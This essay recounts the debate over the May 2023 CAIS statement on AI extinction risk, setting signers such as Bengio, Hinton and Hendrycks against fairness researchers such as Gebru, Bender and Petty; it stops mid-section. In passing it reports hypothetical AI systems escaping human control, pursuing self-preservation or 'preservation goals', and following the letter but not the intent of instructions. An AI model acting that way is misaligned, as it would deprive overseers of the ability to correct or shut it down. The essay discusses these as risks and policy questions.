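# How fairness and accountability researchers answered the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk

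## The one-sentence statement and the researchers who objected to it

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the same day that more than 350 people had signed it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable AI systems.

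Many researchers who study bias, discrimination, labor and accountability in AI rejected the statement, some within hours. Some critics thought the danger was imaginary and the warning was a kind of advertising. Others accepted that the danger might be real but denied that it should rank among the world's most urgent problems.

### What the signers put their names to

In the short preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) acknowledges that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public already discuss "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI". It explains that its statement covers only one of them because people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. CAIS wanted to make that easier, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone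 knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Concern about extinction is not common knowledge if a scientist who privately worries about it supposes that colleagues would find the worry foolish, even if half of those colleagues worry too.

David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Cambridge, had the idea of using one sentence. He later told the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that extinction had been a "taboo topic" for most of the preceding decade, one that researchers feared would damage their careers (*Evidence Number 025*, 2026). Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of CAIS, gave a similar explanation at the launch, calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed fears about AI only in private (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*,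 2023).

CAIS kept the statement short for the same reason. Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list dilutes the message and gives people who share the general worry something to disagree about. CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent scientists, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. It then reached several of the large AI companies, where some employees also signed.

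The Center for AI Safety also verified each name by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). An open letter on AI two months earlier had shown the need for such checks. Its organizers had to remove false signatures, including one in the name of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Hendrix reported in *AI researchers, executives call for pause on training new systems*. At the time of that report, the list still included John Wick, a film character played by Keanu Reeves.

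DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* lists what the one-sentence statement leaves out: what the risks are, how severe the signers think they are, how anyone might reduce them, and who should be responsible for doing so. The statement does rank the risk, but only loosely, because "alongside" could mean that extinction from AI deserves as much effort as nuclear war, or only that it belongs somewhere on the same list. CAIS leaned toward the stronger reading. It claimed in the headline of its press release that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War", and in the text called it one of the world's most important problems.

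At least some critics also read the sentence in the strong sense. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) took "global priorities" to mean the most important and most urgent problems facing humanity. They also found "from AI" ambiguous, and thought it implied an autonomous system acting against human wishes, which leaves out people who use AI recklessly or maliciously. Krueger took a broader view. In an interview with Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, Krueger denied being "wedded to some particular kind of risk", but added that extinction through AI systems escaping control had historically been the most controversial kind. Critics of the statement are therefore often objecting to one reading of it, and a signature is weak evidence of how the signer read it.

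### From the pause letter to the June declaration

The statement was the second public warning that spring. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most powerful language model. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, responded with an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. The pause letter, as it is usually known, is dated 22 March but seems to have become public on the 28th. More than 1,000 researchers and technologists signed it early on, including Elon Musk. It covers much more ground than the CAIS sentence, including propaganda, the automation of jobs, and "nonhuman minds" that might replace humanity. It calls for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories will not stop by themselves, and for new regulators, audits,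 watermarks for synthetic media and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

To support its opening claim that AI can pose profound risks to society, the pause letter cites a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever-larger language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". Four of that paper's authors objected to the letter. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March that they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, but that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, including the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

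That complaint was a little too sweeping, since the letter asks whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with untruth, and it calls for liability. But it doesn't mention the workers who label data and filter the output of these systems, and it places most of the dangers it describes in the future. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, also had a more practical objection, telling Reuters that it was unclear what would count as "more powerful than GPT4" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

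In May, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met President Biden and Vice President Harris in Washington to discuss regulation. On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that "regulatory intervention by governments will be critical", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, IBM Ask Senate to Act on AI After Past Tech Failures* (2023). Roose reported that Altman also supported requiring makers of the largest models to get a government license. In the week before the statement came out, Altman and two other OpenAI executives proposed an international body for AI safety modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The statement endorses none of these ideas, but anyone following the news when it came out on 30 May would have known that Altman, one of its most famous signers, supported them.

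The two warnings also drew different support from industry. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not signed the pause letter and had rejected the call for a voluntary pause, according to O'Brien. Two months later, Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer signed the CAIS sentence, as did Hassabis and two Google executives in charge of AI policy. Meta's leaders did not sign it. The pause letter called for companies to immediately stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, while the CAIS sentence made no specific request of them. The signatures alone do not show why any particular executive signed.

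The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by Timnit Gebru, republished the March reply to the pause letter on the day CAIS released its statement. Parts of that reply did not apply well to the CAIS sentence, which does not mention a flourishing future or call on society to "adapt" to AI. DAIR's central point still applied: harms come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and regulation should start there. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, was blunter in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, calling the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Lazar and colleagues published their more limited objection the same day.

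The following week, the Center for AI Safety tried to narrow its differences with these critics. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponization as further risks that society must address. It also supported several proposals from AI ethics researchers, including making developers legally liable for harm their systems cause and ensuring that a human could override automated decisions.

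In June, members of the field's main annual conference, then meeting in Chicago, issued their own declaration on AI harms and policy. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported more than 150 signatures then, and the total later passed 250. David Krueger signed the declaration.

### Fairness and accountability research

Most of the objections came from researchers in fairness and accountability, a field also called AI ethics, which studies how automated systems discriminate, whom they harm and who is responsible for the harm. The field usually examines systems already in use or close to it, such as software that helps decide which patients receive care, face-recognition tools used by police, and chatbots trained on text full of old prejudices. Some researchers audit these systems by running them on people from different groups and comparing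 the errors. Others trace where the training data came from and who labeled it, or ask which laws apply when a decision goes wrong.

The field's main meeting is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), whose 2021 proceedings include the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. In the June declaration, members of FAccT described their work as showing how to "design, audit, or resist" AI systems. The word "resist" leaves room for the conclusion that a system should not be used at all. The signatories work in computer science departments, law schools and civil liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union. Some work at Google, Microsoft and Salesforce, so the field is partly inside the industry it criticizes.

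Four institutes recur in the dispute. Gebru founded DAIR after leaving Google, and *Ousted Google ethics executive sees A.I. as a ‘gold rush’* (Pringle, 2023) describes her departure as an ouster. The AI Now Institute, where Sarah Myers West works, concentrates on policy toward large technology companies. It wrote the open letter containing the proposals on liability and human override that CAIS endorsed. Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased AI, especially face recognition. Data & Society, represented here by Janet Haven, studies the social effects of data and automation. Gebru, West, Buolamwini and Haven all signed the FAccT declaration.

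### Three views of the statement

*AI Risks*, an essay published on Schneier on Security in autumn 2023, proposes telling the camps apart by their vocabulary. One speaks of safety, another of ethics or integrity, and others of security or economics. Vocabulary is a rough guide, but it would put Lazar and Gebru in the same camp despite an important disagreement between them. It is more useful to ask whether AI could plausibly cause human extinction and, if so, whether preventing it should be among governments' most urgent priorities.

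On the strong reading of their sentence, the signers think that future AI systems could threaten human existence and that the time to prepare is before such systems exist. Hendrycks told O'Brien that society could manage "urgent, ongoing harms" while starting to address the catastrophes that might follow.

Gebru and colleagues reject the first question as badly posed. They consider "powerful digital minds" imaginary and argue that talk of them makes products look more capable than they are and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They wrote in March that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". On this view, a warning about extinction does damage even if everyone who signs it is sincere.

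Lazar and colleagues accept that recent advances may have raised the probability that some future system will "go rogue and wipe out humanity", but they object to ranking that risk above present harms. They think most signers believe such a system is some way off and depends on a scientific advance that nobody can predict, whereas AI is already causing harm that governments could reduce now. Lazar sat on the FAccT executive committee that issued the June declaration and Narayanan signed it, so this position was held within the field as well as offered to it as a compromise. Two years later, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) still held that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources.

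## Why the signers put extinction first

### Making a private worry public

Dan Hendrycks told Roose that even people inside the field wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", when many of their colleagues admitted to the same fears in private. David Krueger said people used to mock him for raising the subject. As O'Brien reported in *Experts* (2023), Krueger attributed some of the silence to scientists' fear of seeming to suggest "consciousness or AI doing something magic".

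CAIS wanted to create "common knowledge" that researchers were worried, and an anonymous survey would have helped only a little. A researcher who read that half the field was worried still wouldn't know which colleagues were worried or whether they had read the same survey, and so couldn't predict how a department or a grant panel would treat someone who voiced the same worry. A list of names in the newspapers creates common knowledge because every reader can see who signed and can assume that colleagues have seen it too. Hendrycks also had a wider audience in mind, telling Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*).

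The statement drew more signers because it left out remedies. Hendrycks had spoken of avoiding a menu of 30 interventions. If each of the 30 were acceptable to 95% of the people who worry about extinction, and their objections were independent, only about 21% would accept the whole menu (0.95 to the 30th power). Real objections overlap, so the loss would be smaller. But readers would still assume that anyone who hadn't signed was not worried about extinction, when that person may only have disliked one proposal.

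The drawback of such a short statement was that people could sign it for quite different reasons. The security researcher Bruce Schneier signed it, then explained two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had read the statement as putting AI in "the same bucket" as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He agreed with Lazar, Howard and Narayanan that more urgent risks deserve more weight, and regretted not having looked harder at the word "extinction".

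Schneier may be unusual. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who volunteered to help draft the statement and collect signatures, reported that many of the researchers who signed had explained their worry that people might, in this decade or later ones, build powerful systems they could not control (Brauner and Chan (2023), *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*). But the list doesn't distinguish these researchers from signers like Schneier. It became common knowledge that hundreds of experts would sign the statement, which is slightly weaker than common knowledge that they all feared extinction.

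The subject did become easier to raise. Max Tegmark, a signer and the president of the Future of Life Institute, said of his group's pause letter and the new statement: "Our letter mainstreamed pausing, this mainstreams extinction" (SBS, *AI could lead to extinction of humanity*). The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety also pointed to a change of tone in Washington, where the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months earlier and a new federal research plan now called for work on existential risk. But the White House had published that plan a week before the statement, so some of the change was not due to the statement.

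### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio gave his reasons for signing on 1 June 2023, in Democracy Now!'s *Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*. In the previous few months, after using ChatGPT, he had changed his mind about how soon machines could reach human-level intelligence. He had expected it to take many more decades, if not centuries, and now thought it might take only a few years. He was surprised by how little the methods had changed. Engineers had built much larger systems and trained them on much more data, and he thought that doing so again could bring similar progress.

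Geoffrey Hinton had come to a similar view for a different reason. In a clip on the same program, he said he had always assumed the brain was better than computer models of it, and had suddenly realized the models might already be better. He had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. By August, according to Brauner and Chan, he expected AI to surpass people broadly within five to 20 years.

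Bengio's other reason was the difficulty of telling a machine what people want. A system might "satisfy the letter of our instructions, but not the intention", and a system smarter than its makers could do great damage that way. He compared the problem with how society handles corporations. People want companies to provide useful goods and services but can't simply order them to, so they let companies maximize profit within the law, and some companies find loopholes or influence the law itself. Bengio also feared that people, including terrorists and armies, would use such a machine recklessly or to do harm on purpose. He conceded that "we don't fully understand how these scenarios can unfold", a gap that critics would strongly attack.

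Shorter timelines did not lead every researcher to sign. Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July, in the *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), that he, Hinton and Yann LeCun had all revised their estimates of when machines would match people's broad abilities. But LeCun, who shared their Turing Award and headed AI research at Meta at the time, had not signed the statement, and Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, lists him among those who think the probability of an existential catastrophe is effectively zero. LeCun seems to disagree with the other two less about when such machines will arrive than about whether people will be able to control them.

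### A small chance of a very large loss

The CAIS sentence contains no probability. Yet anyone who compares extinction with pandemics and nuclear war needs at least a rough one, since it makes little sense to rank dangers by their worst outcome alone. The usual way to combine the two is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill, which gives the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing all 8 billion people is an expected loss of 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives. A pandemic that was certain to come and would kill 20 million people is only a quarter as bad by this measure. So a signer can think extinction very unlikely and still place it near the top of the list. (The sum counts only people alive now; including future generations would make it larger.)

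Bengio has made a similar argument, though without the multiplication. In remarks published by Fortune (2025), he said extinction is so bad that "even if there was only a 1% chance it could happen" the risk would be unacceptable. He took the same view of lesser catastrophes, such as the destruction of democracies. In an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he wrote that scientists should not make claims they can't support, but decision-makers have to take precautions while they are still uncertain. He later wrote that decision theory, applied to this much uncertainty, leads to the precautionary principle, the rule that a grave enough danger justifies protective measures before anyone has proved it is real (Bengio, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*).

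The precautionary principle is easier to apply than an expected loss because it requires only a danger that nobody can rule out, not an exact probability. For the same reason, it can't determine how much a government should spend. An expected loss can't determine that either, because the value of spending depends on how much it lowers the probability. A program that cuts the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% saves 8 million lives in expectation. If nothing anyone can do today would change the chance, an expected loss of 80 million lives is no reason to spend anything today.

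The signers believed that early work would reduce the risk of extinction. Hendrycks did not think that ChatGPT or GPT-4 could cause such a catastrophe, and compared the signers to the nuclear scientists of the 1930s, who warned about the bomb before anyone had built one. The Center for AI Safety quoted him in its press release making the same point about pandemics, which the public hardly thought about before COVID-19. Brauner and Chan added that even 20 years is little time to create global institutions. Bill McKibben, who wrote one of the first popular books on global warming, told O'Brien that he had signed because the world failed to heed the early warnings about climate change.

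Hinton had a more political reason for the nuclear comparison. A nuclear war could kill everybody, so rival governments have a common interest in preventing one, and he hoped that the United States, China, Europe and Japan might cooperate in the same way to prevent extinction from AI. He also thought that stopping development was infeasible, so it was unclear what they would cooperate on.

### Where the probabilities come from

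The argument's obvious weakness is the 1% figure. An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at 1% bases it on records of past fires. Historians can also count past pandemics, at least roughly. There has never been a nuclear war between great powers, but analysts know how many warheads exist and what each of them does. Extinction from AI has no past cases either, and estimates of its likelihood rest on judgment about machines that do not exist yet.

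The estimates therefore vary widely. Field contrasts LeCun's near-zero with the 99% chance of existential catastrophe given by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist. If both men meant extinction, the expected loss would range from almost nobody to 7.9 billion people. Field also cites AI Impacts, a project that surveys thousands of authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Roughly 40% of its respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI above 10%. That is a striking figure for researchers to report about their own field, but "catastrophic" covers more than extinction, and most respondents did not go above 10%.

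Field's own survey, from early 2025, went to 1,090 people and drew 111 replies, mostly from academics. It did not ask for a probability. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements instead, and their answers help to explain why a single number is hard to find:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
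| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The first and third rows add up to more than 100%, so a fair number of respondents must think both that researchers should worry about catastrophe and that people exaggerate it. That combination is close to Schneier's position, and it is a reason not to treat the 77% as support for the CAIS sentence, at least on the strong reading.

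Field also found that the least worried respondents knew least about the arguments. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. It is the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goals are. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may be right, but worry could also lead to knowledge, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most came through a single fellowship program.

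A signer does not need the experts to agree. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that the more worried experts are right, and takes them to mean a 10% risk of extinction, still gets a 1% risk, or 80 million expected deaths. But the same reasoning works for any alarming forecast from someone with good credentials. The 1% is based on trust in a group of people and not on any observation of an AI system. That seems enough to justify research into the danger, but it is a weak basis for ranking AI beside nuclear war.

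The simple sum leaves out the harm that precautions can do. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* offers no probabilities and recommends that governments try to reduce the uncertainty and make society more resilient. It warns that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would make matters "much worse" if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose main harms included inequality. Anyone judging a particular measure would have to weigh that harm against the lives it might save. Because the CAIS sentence proposes no measure, this objection doesn't apply to it, but nobody can say whether acting on it would be worthwhile.

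### "Yes/and"

Hendrycks wrote when the statement appeared that people who feared present harms would be neglected faced a "yes/and" choice, not an "either/or" one. Popular Science also quoted his view that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to prioritize only them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, went further, telling ABC News that the idea that governments can't address both present harms and extinction risk was "actually poisonous".

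When Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League challenged them on Democracy Now!, Bengio and Tegmark both replied with the medical analogy that nobody abandons cancer prevention because it distracts from preventing strokes. Bengio also expected some of the work on present harms and extinction risk to overlap. He thought a regulator that monitors AI systems and controls access to the dangerous ones would help against disinformation and discrimination as well as extinction, and that a country whose democracy AI had destabilized would be less able to deal with extinction risk. Brauner and Chan traced both kinds of harm to common causes.

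This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks that concern about extinction must crowd out everything else. It is a weaker reply to someone who asks how much attention and money each risk should get. Health ministries work on cancer and strokes at the same time, but they still have to divide a budget between them, and they can use death rates to do it. No comparable data exist for extinction from AI.

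### The signers since 2023

Several of the best-known signers have since called for remedies that the statement left out. In October 2025 Tegmark's institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support (the safety guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*). Krueger helped set up a British government institute to study the risks of advanced AI, and has since dismissed many of the methods in use as "silly" and "BS". His new organization, Evitable, wants governments to end the race to superintelligence (Merion West, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*).

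Bengio still thinks extinction is possible within ten years, and he warned in 2025 that companies might build machines with their own "preservation goals" (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*). His project LawZero is trying to design AI that is safe from the start. It has $30 million in funding, which he expects will pay for about 18 months of basic research (The Next Web, *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*).

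Some researchers inside the AI companies now give numerical estimates of the risk of extinction. In a September 2026 post, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to make AI systems behave as intended, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. He added that the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that many people took the post for either a public-relations blunder or a deliberate attempt to sell the product through fear.

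## The case for putting present harms, workers and civil rights first

The critics who rejected the extinction statement outright focused on people whom AI systems had already hurt. In August 2023, Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", published *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* in Scientific American. The article lists wrongful arrests, growing surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Products already on the market cause all of these harms, which Hanna and Bender considered the real threat from AI, rather than its "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

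### What the sentence left out

Governments are responsible for some of the worst cases. Brauner and Chan recounted how the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud based on AI risk profiles, demanded large repayments and pushed the families into poverty. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) describes an older Black woman in Los Angeles who needed housing but kept hearing that her score on a "vulnerability index" made her ineligible. Several appeals failed, and she got a review only after cornering a city official at a public event.

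Building the systems also causes harm. Content moderators in Kenya, some of whom took home as little as $1.32 an hour, reported severe trauma, anxiety and depression after sorting material about child sexual abuse, murder and suicide to help train ChatGPT. Companies used artists' and authors' work as training data without paying them. Dylan Baker of DAIR told Popular Science that the systems' use of resources was "fueling climate collapse".

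Hanna and Bender wrote that "algorithmic management" programs, which direct employees automatically, subject workers to wage theft, or being paid less than they are owed. Their article gives no figures for this but is more specific about the 2023 Hollywood strikes. They wrote that studios wanted to pay actors for a day's work and then use AI replicas of them forever, and to hire writers by the job to repair scripts that AI had drafted. Both disputes are about pay and contracts, which a union can negotiate without taking a position on superintelligence.

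Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told the news site Context in June 2023 that labor organizing and privacy law offered the best chance of dealing with AI's main threats. She expected meaningful regulation to come from demands by the people most at risk, and worried that the technology industry had too much influence over regulators.

### Cost in place of need

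One American health system wanted to give care to the patients who needed it most. Need is hard to measure, so its algorithm used the cost of each patient's health care instead. American health care had historically spent less on Black patients, which Brauner and Chan attribute to institutionalized racism, so the algorithm underestimated how much care those patients needed.

Suppose two patients are equally ill. Over the past year the hospital spent $10,000 on the first, who is white, and $6,000 on the second, who is Black and had fewer tests and appointments. The algorithm predicts that neither patient's costs will change much next year. If the hospital offers extra help to everyone with predicted costs above $8,000, the white patient gets it and the Black patient does not. This can happen even if the software has no data on race and predicts costs perfectly.

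A test of those predictions would therefore find nothing wrong. To find the problem, somebody has to compare how ill Black and white patients with the same score are, which is the kind of audit fairness researchers carry out. The hospital can then switch to a more direct measure of illness, such as diagnoses or test results. This measure is also imperfect, because people who see doctors less often receive fewer diagnoses.

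### A false match in Detroit

Face-recognition software turns a photograph into a set of measurements and searches a database for the faces with the closest measurements. Some face will always be the closest, even when the person in the photograph isn't in the database. A match is therefore only a lead, and police need other evidence to know whether it is right.

In *Racism and the Abuse of Technology*, Goodman and Moynihan (2023) discuss the CAIS statement alongside the case of Porcha Woodruff, a young Black mother in Detroit. Face recognition software wrongly matched her to a suspect in an armed robbery and carjacking. According to her account in Common Dreams, six police officers came to her door. They arrested her when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours. The charges were dismissed, and she sued the city. Detroit police had wrongly arrested another Black resident,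 Robert Williams, in 2020, and by August 2023 the city faced three lawsuits over arrests based on face recognition.

Researchers had warned that such software made more mistakes with some faces than with others. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that label a face as male or female and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, against 0.8% for white men, as Rolling Stone India reported. Those figures gave police departments a good reason to distrust the technology. They do not measure how often police arrest the wrong person, however, because labeling a face is a different task from matching it to a suspect.

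### "Whose extinction?"

In their reply to the pause letter, which DAIR republished on the day of the CAIS statement, Gebru and colleagues argued that warnings about powerful future machines misdescribe the problem. This goes further than asking for present harms to be added to the signers' list of global priorities. They wrote that the race to build ever larger systems is "not a preordained path" but a series of decisions that companies make for profit. They wanted the law to hold those companies accountable for what their products generate and to make them disclose their training data and model designs.

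The strongest form of the argument is about responsibility. The CAIS statement refers to extinction "from AI", which names no perpetrator, and it has no particular victims because everybody would die. In the Detroit case, a police department decided to use the software and a woman spent 11 hours in custody. Courts, unions and regulators need to know who caused an injury and who suffered it, and a warning about the whole species identifies neither. *It's time to talk about the real AI risks* (Ryan-Mosley, 2023) quotes Gebru making the point about perpetrators bluntly at RightsCon, a digital-rights conference in Costa Rica that June: "Ascribing agency to a tool is a mistake".

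Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch asked "Whose extinction?" and called the talk of humanity's future "a bit cynical" when historically marginalized people were already suffering harm. She was especially worried about companies using chatbots for mental health therapy, which she thought the technology was not fit for. Human Rights Watch had asked similar questions in *Pandora's Box* (2023), published four weeks before the statement, including who decides where the data behind these systems comes from.

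Margaret Mitchell told Reuters in March that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". The reply she wrote with Gebru and Bender describes some of the people she may have had in mind: immigrants facing "digital border walls", gig workers struggling to pay their bills, and women "being forced to wear specific clothing". The last example probably refers to Iran. Police there have used face recognition to enforce laws on women's dress, and more than one million women reportedly received texts warning that they could lose their cars after cameras recorded them without headscarves, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

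Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's ethics team, told Rolling Stone that people who fear extinction tend to be rich enough, white enough or male enough to escape structural inequality. Privilege may well affect what people worry about, but it cannot show that their warning is wrong. Extinction would also kill the immigrants, gig workers and Iranian women on DAIR's list, many of whom have less power than a technology executive to prevent it.

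Hanna and Bender tried to show that the warning was wrong. They compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the toys that give stock answers to any question, and denied that the models understood or reasoned about anything. That comparison is much less convincing now that the models have improved. But the rest of their case doesn't depend on it, because software can underpay someone or misidentify a face without understanding anything.

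They also wanted policy to rest on solid research into actual harms, and dismissed much of the work from corporate laboratories as "junk science" that outsiders could not reproduce. Their complaint about secrecy was fair, since OpenAI had claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data but refused to let anyone see the data. But policy based only on observed harms would ignore any danger that has not happened yet, even when there are good reasons to expect it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that lawmakers also consider modeling, simulations, historical comparisons and deliberate attempts to make a system fail.

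Amnesty International was less dismissive of future risks. In its *Global* (2023), Eliza Campbell and Michael Kleinman saw a "brutal double irony" in the statement: people responsible for creating the technology were warning about it, and their companies already had the power to make it safer. (Brauner and Chan pointed out that most signers did not work for industry.) Campbell and Kleinman wanted companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a procedure set out in United Nations principles in which a company looks for actual and potential harms, makes them public, reduces them and compensates people where appropriate.

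They accepted that the worst harms of a new technology are hard to foresee, and gave the example of Meta's role in the 2017 ethnic cleansing of the Rohingya in Myanmar. They proposed using the design stage to consult the communities a product is most likely to harm. Amnesty has continued to focus on people alive today, and its latest report on the subject, *Violations in the Shell* (2026), covers the human rights harms of generative AI.

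Later in 2023, Myers West and Kak, of the AI Now Institute, argued in The Atlantic that discussions of AI often have little to do with how governments and companies actually use it. They cited patients who had wrongly lost health coverage and the target-selection systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. They also described unemployment systems "designed to embed austerity politics" and workplace surveillance meant to reduce employees' autonomy. In these last two cases the software does what its owners want, so making it more accurate or better at following instructions would not help the people subjected to it.

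### The FAccT declaration

The field's collective statement in June was milder than any of this. Its signatories "welcome the growing calls" to develop AI in ways that protect the public interest and fundamental rights. They write that their research has long anticipated harm from AI systems "of all levels of complexity and capability". Their two examples are biased or inaccurate algorithms that deny people life-saving health care and language models that worsen manipulation and misinformation. They end by telling policymakers that tools for a safer technological future already exist and that governments should make full use of them.

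The declaration never mentions extinction or the CAIS statement. FAccT members seem to have wanted to remind lawmakers, when AI was suddenly in the news, that a body of research on its harms already existed. The declaration is nearly as vague as the CAIS sentence, since it names no law to pass and no tool to adopt. It is weak evidence of what the field thought about extinction, because both Gebru and someone who agreed with the CAIS statement could sign it.

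### Petty, Tegmark and Bengio

Democracy Now! brought the two sides together on 1 June 2023, two days after the statement came out, with Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, Max Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio as guests. After the two men explained their fears, Petty said that many women had been warning about existing harms for years, and named Gebru, Buolamwini, Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Alondra Nelson. She described discrimination in medicine, police surveillance of protesters, and false arrests in Detroit. She said the people now warning about the future were "mostly white men who are in the tech industry" who had not listened to those women.

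Tegmark replied that he strongly supported everything Petty had said about present harms, but he rejected the idea that anyone had to choose between addressing those harms and preventing extinction, and made his comparison with cancer and strokes. He also warned that infighting among people who wanted to rein in the technology companies would help those companies' lobbyists. He added that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That remark fits poorly with the medical comparison. If extinction makes every other problem irrelevant, preventing it seems to come first whenever it competes with them for time or money, which was what Petty's side feared.

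The host asked Petty about regulation, and she pointed to several things the US government was already doing, including its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which calls for protection from algorithmic discrimination and for a human alternative to automated decisions. She agreed that the two groups should cooperate. But she said that people who work in ethics had never been unwilling to do so, and that companies had closed their ethics departments and Google had fired Gebru for warning about large language models before ChatGPT existed. (Google maintains that Gebru resigned.)

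Bengio took Petty's criticism personally. He said he had worked in 2016 on the Montreal Declaration, which centers on ethics and social injustice, and had since created a human rights department at his research center. "I think these accusations are just false," he said. Petty had not accused him by name, and at the end of the program she said that she respected both men's work and had not meant to attack it. She still wanted to start with existing threats, because people were "already dying from health discrimination with algorithms".

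Bengio's record is a good defense for him, but the charge had more force against Geoffrey Hinton. Sixteen women and nonbinary experts, including Gebru and Noble, had already made it in a letter described in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns* (2023), published three weeks before the statement. They called Hinton's recent comments the latest case of an old habit of taking warnings seriously only when they come from a "masculine tech executive". Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as machines taking over. He later told Rolling Stone that he still thought so, but that bias and discrimination "need to be confronted urgently".

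Hinton answered by ranking the risks, which gives Petty's side little reason to think that present harms would get more than second place. Still, the fact that powerful men ignored an earlier warning doesn't make their own warning false. It is a better argument about who should advise governments, and Gebru and colleagues used it that way. They wanted the people most affected to have a say in what gets built, rather than leaving the decision to unelected technology executives or academics who depended on Silicon Valley for money.

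### Do present harms and extinction risk share causes?

Brauner and Chan answered the critics in August with an argument that went further than Tegmark's. They argued that present harms and extinction risk have the same causes, so a government that addressed those causes would not have to choose between the two problems. Chan had signed both the FAccT declaration and the CAIS statement.

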